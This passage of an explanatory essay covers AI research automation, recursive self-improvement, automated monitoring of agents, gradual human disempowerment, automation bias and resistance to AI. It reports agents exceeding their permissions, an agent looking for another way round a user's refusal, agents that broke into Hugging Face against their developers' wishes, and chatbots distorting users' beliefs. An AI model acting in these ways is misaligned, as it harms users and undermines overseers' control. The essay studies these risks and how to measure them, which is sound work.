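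The word "leads" may suggest more independence than Claude has, since a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result. A 26 percent share also may not make research much faster. Suppose this is a share of working time, and Claude does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. A 100-day project would then take 74 days, which makes research about 35 percent faster. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. AI also speeds up work that people still lead, but checking its output takes time. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with this rough calculation.

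Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a skeptic, called an earlier Anthropic report a "bait and switch" because he thought it showed people coding faster with AI's help, not a system that improves itself. Tom's Hardware points out that the report didn't separate the progress due to AI's own work from that due to more computing power, more data and human research. Outsiders can't easily separate these either. As Anthropic acknowledges, public tests measure what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

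Supervision is also becoming automated. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If people spent five minutes reading each flagged record, Anthropic would need about 200 full-time staff for the job.

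Anthropic's employees can presumably still switch the agents off. But they rely mostly on other software to learn in time that they should, so their effective control is limited by how well that software works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more research, and whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. In one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety.

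### Whether the improvement feeds on itself

Better AI could speed up research, which would in turn produce better AI. Whether this cycle accelerates or fades depends on how much each round adds to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when it would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if neither the number of researchers nor the computing power for training grew.

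They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, and multiply three quantities:

- **Return to research.** How much a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves the algorithms, also in percent. Their estimate is about 1.
- **Research gained from better AI.** How much research productivity rises with each extra point on the index. This is the most uncertain quantity.
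- **Capability gained from better algorithms.** Their estimate is about 6.5, on a scale that fits the index.

Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Surveyed Anthropic staff said that a recent Claude model had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point over 16 points. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

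With a gain of 9 percent per point, the product is about 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in the algorithms would then lead to a further 0.6 percent, then about 0.35 percent, and so on, adding up to roughly 2.5 percent. AI would amplify human research a good deal, but the process would die out if people stopped adding to it. If the product rose above 1, each round of improvement would be bigger than the one before.

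The gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates were "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

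There are also reasons to expect the process to slow down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. The robots can quickly pick the low apples, but people may still have to pick the high ones. The Decoder describes a METR experiment that fits this picture. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to speed it up further, and they made only small contributions. But the volunteers had also struggled to make further gains, needing roughly 16 hours of work for each percent.

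Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. AI might then become very good at improving its own test scores long before it could run a hospital. That would give most people more time to adapt, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about hacking, because agents can practice that against a computer too.

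Even an AI system that could design its successor would need chips, electricity and a building to train it in. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power among the likely bottlenecks, and they cite at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. So people can slow AI down without understanding how it works, as long as they control the buildings and the power supply. But better algorithms weaken this control. By one measure, training a model as good as GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. A legal limit on computing power would therefore have to keep falling to hold AI's abilities where they are.

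## How people could lose influence without any machine revolt

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody at OpenAI wanted. But people could also lose influence to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that this influence depends on.

All four premises of the assurance could seem to hold while people lost influence. A hospital's managers would choose each new AI system and be free to turn it down. Voters could still elect a parliament to restrict such systems, and the systems would follow instructions. Yet after 20 years the managers might be approving whatever the software recommended, and the parliament might have little reason to listen to the voters.

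### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in a permanent catastrophe even if AI improves only in small steps. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work and thought.
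3. As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where companies or governments already gain by harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
5. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep in the others.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

Most of the argument rests on the influence people have without trying. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century. A company that sells coffee has to please people because they have money, and most of them have it because another company needs their work. If AI did that work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

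Governments have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. When this need weakens, governments may be able to ignore their citizens, as those that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often can.

Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending. If half the population stops working and buying for a month in protest, the government loses 40 percent of that month's revenue. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90 percent of revenue, and people's work and spending supply the rest, the same protest costs it 5 percent.

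In culture, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and summarize could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney," a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, all without anyone planning it. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. The episode did little harm.

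### How a loss in one area spreads

If the economy stopped needing people, a government could protect them by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies would also have more money for lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

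People might notice that they are losing influence and still not stop it. Managers who insist on human decisions may lose business to competitors who don't, and each person who hands a task to AI may be right that it saves time. Prosperity could also hide the change. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever, crime is low, and human art flourishes, but people have less and less say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford.

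The historical part of the argument is plausible but not conclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were there first. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI did most of the work. Retired people have a lot of political influence in many countries because they vote, even though few of them do paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that human officials and soldiers, many of whom have retired parents, still carry out the result of an election. If AI systems did those jobs too, votes might be easier to ignore.

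Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they think people can still intervene. Making AI obedient wouldn't be enough, because each system could follow its owner's instructions while people as a whole lost influence.

### Harms that accumulate until something breaks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

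Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

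Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the one described by Kulveit and colleagues they may work better than ever while no longer serving people. The two scenarios therefore call for different precautions. Backup power and separate computer networks could stop a blackout from spreading, but they would not help citizens whose government no longer depends on them.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and she points to how quickly covid disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy was growing again within about a year, and the same connections helped distribute vaccines. Her scenario makes it believable that harms from AI could add up to a disaster, but it gives much less reason to think the disaster would be permanent.

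If Kasirzadeh is right, though, someone who works on surveillance or fake videos today is also reducing the larger risk.

### A signature on every decision

Suppose a group of hospitals requires a person to check every recommendation its ranking tool makes, and a proper check takes five minutes. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the checks take about 83 hours, which requires about 10 people working eight hours each. At 100,000 a day, they require about 1,040 people.

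If the group kept only its 10 reviewers, they would have just under three seconds for each recommendation. They would still have the formal right to reject any recommendation, and a human would still sign every decision. But nobody can read a patient's record in three seconds, so the reviewers would have lost effective control without anyone taking away their authority.

The reviewers could instead check a random 1,000 of the 100,000 properly. If the tool gets 2 percent wrong, they would find about 20 mistakes a day and could estimate its error rate quite well. The hospitals could use that estimate to decide whether to keep the tool. But the tool would have ranked about 1,980 other patients wrongly that day, and nobody would know which ones. A rarer fault that affects 10 patients a day would appear in the sample only about once every 10 days.

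### Approving without checking

Even people who have time to check a tool's advice often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. It is compatible with algorithm aversion, because a person can turn against a tool after seeing its mistakes and still approve mistakes she doesn't notice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A nurse might follow the ranking tool's wrong advice, or she might overlook a very sick patient because the tool didn't flag him.

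Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found much the same with AI agents' requests for permission. Some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that overreached, and the participants themselves had approved 133 of them. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the agent to ask each time instead of settling the matter beforehand. A flat ban on using private data would have blocked every overreaching use of it without blocking anything the tasks required. The participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules, so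 asking to be consulted was reasonable, but it protected them badly.

Outside the laboratory, some people stop reading agents' requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what approving it would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

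A company could mistake its customers' constant approval of an agent's requests for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing didn't always help. One interviewee turned down several requests, watched the agent try another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

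Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. In those four, experts worked on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine used paid online workers who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. An emergency nurse has much better reasons to check a recommendation than they did, but the survey doesn't show that she would still check carefully after approving 500 good ones in a row.

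Having people decide before they see the AI's advice also helps, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes. Having the AI explain its advice is a less reliable remedy, since explanations can make people rely on it more. But a nurse who has to rank each patient before seeing the tool's answer saves no time, so a hospital that bought the tool to cut costs is unlikely to ask her to.

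### Handing over personal decisions

People also hand over decisions when nobody is pressing them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her values or lead her to act against them. In some, users asked for complete messages to a romantic partner, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for more. A few later wrote that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me."

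Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

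Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If that holds generally, a company that trains its chatbot to please people may make the problem worse, and customers won't punish it. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't say why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

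These numbers warrant caution. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Claude did the rating, and the researchers report that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a person's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The conversations also don't show what people did afterward, so the true rate of harm could be higher.

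In Pew and Elon University's 2022 survey, 56 percent of respondents doubted that AI systems would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions by 2035. One of the main reasons they gave was that people like convenience. Anderson and Rainie (2023) report in *The Future of Human Agency* that respondents thought most people had ignored the controls they already had. The 44 percent who disagreed often expected customers to demand control and companies to supply it, or expected new laws to help.

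That split is weak evidence of what experts believed. Pew and Elon invited more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to share the link, and 540 answered. Anderson and Rainie call the exercise nonscientific and say it represents only those who took part. They also describe the 44 percent as people who "hope or expect" that systems will leave users in control, which mixes wishes with forecasts. The question was about how companies would design their systems, so someone who answered no might still have expected laws or protests to give people control. One respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, thought the question in 2035 would be which humans are in control.

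### Jedlička's objection

In both slow scenarios, people are mostly passive. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes the scenarios unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of technological determinism because, in his view, they extend today's technical and economic trends into the future and treat society as something AI acts on.

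He objects in particular to how they use feedback. In their scenarios, he says, each change only makes the next one worse, as when AI companies use their profits to buy political influence, which brings them more profit. He thinks they leave out feedback that works against the danger. For example, layoffs could anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts automation.

According to Jedlička, people's response to AI will depend on how they interpret it as well as on what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organize against it even if bad management was the real cause.

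Jedlička gives examples of people who fought back against new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil the data that companies use for training. Jedlička expects skilled workers who lose their jobs to AI to organize better than the Luddites could. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists," whose income depends on AI, and "anti-AI radicals," who have lost work or freedom to it.

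He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both AI companies and public debate. Even within one family, a girl who grows up with an AI companion might become attached to it, while her brother might rebel against a machine that keeps telling him what to do.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI. A technological singularity would be the arrival of such AI. He argues that the social singularity could come first and stop the technological one, so predicting that AI will take over might help prevent a takeover.

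### Whether the objection is fair

Jedlička overstates how much the two scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes partial recoveries, and she mentions feedback that holds off a crisis until the feedback becomes too weak. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, though the government in her account responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and give reasons to think that each would become less effective.

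Kulveit and his colleagues aren't determinists either, since they think people can steer technology. Kulveit argued this against Mechanize, and the group recommends taxes on AI, limits on what AI may own and faster democratic procedures. But they put a lot of weight on competition and say little about who would fight for those measures or how a fight might go. Jedlička is right about this, and the events of 2026 support him. Three months after his paper came out in August, American voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they had the chance.

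Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that unrest might come only after gradual disempowerment had gone on for a long time. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they usually have before.

### Whether resistance would come in time

Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile machines kept spreading. The farm laborers also faced harsh punishment, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. One possible reason is that farmers still needed the laborers for the August harvest, even though threshing machines took away their winter work.

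If people lose this kind of leverage while their anger is still growing, they could miss their best chance. Suppose 80 percent of a country's work today requires people, and this share falls by 8 points a year. Meanwhile, the share of workers willing to strike against AI starts at 5 percent and rises by 5 points a year.

| Year | Work only people can do (%) | Workers willing to strike (%) | Work a strike would stop (%) |
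|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 48 | 25 | 12 |
| 6 | 32 | 35 | 11 |
| 8 | 16 | 45 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

The strike would be most powerful after four or five years, when about a quarter of workers supported it. By the time a majority supported it, it would stop nothing. The numbers are invented, and slower automation or faster-growing anger would improve the workers' chances. But Jedlička's argument depends on influence growing with resistance, and the example shows why that isn't guaranteed.

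People have leverage besides strikes. Their votes keep their legal force even if they lose their jobs, and AI companies still need permits, land and electricity. People may also use their leverage before they lose it if, as Jedlička suggests, they react to what they expect instead of waiting for it to happen. Most Americans who voted against data centers hadn't lost a job to AI, and New York's nurses won their contract while hospitals still needed them.

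People are less likely to resist early if the change is comfortable. The Luddites knew what they had lost and which machines were responsible. Someone whose income keeps rising while her vote matters a little less each year has no particular machine to blame, and may not want to complain. This makes relative disempowerment a harder case for Jedlička than mass unemployment. AI could also help governments find and break up protests before they grow, and a security force of machines would have no members who might refuse to act against the protesters.

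### What would show that people are losing influence

People can depend on AI without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still decides where to go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. The most informative tests therefore check whether people can still change an outcome when they try.

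Approval rates are a poor test of human review, because staff who approve 98 percent of recommendations may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading. A hospital could check by mixing 100 deliberately wrong rankings of invented patients in with the real ones. If reviewers catch 90 of them this year, 60 next year and 30 the year after, their review is turning into a formality. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a more precise measure. Researchers record a person's own judgment, show her wrong advice, and count how often she gives up a correct answer.

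Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. The table combines some of their ideas with simpler tests.

| What to observe | Would suggest lost influence | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer every year | Reviewers keep catching most of them |
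| A day without the tool | Staff can't do the work | Staff do it, though more slowly |
| Strikes | Employers carry on without the strikers | Employers have to bargain |
| Wages as a share of national income | A long fall while AI's share rises | The share stays near 60 percent |
| New laws on AI | Laws pass but companies' practices don't change | Companies change or withdraw systems |
| Governments that rely less on taxing wages | They cut schools and ignore voters | They keep serving voters as before |

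Some of these signs would be ambiguous on their own. Wages could fall as a share of income because of trade or weaker unions, and a strike can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If several signs moved in the same direction for years, it would be harder to attribute them to other causes.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and suggests tracking the same measures over time. Tracking has to start early to show a decline. For example, if a hospital first tests its reviewers with planted errors in 2035, it may find that they catch 30 in 100, but it won't know whether they used to catch 90.
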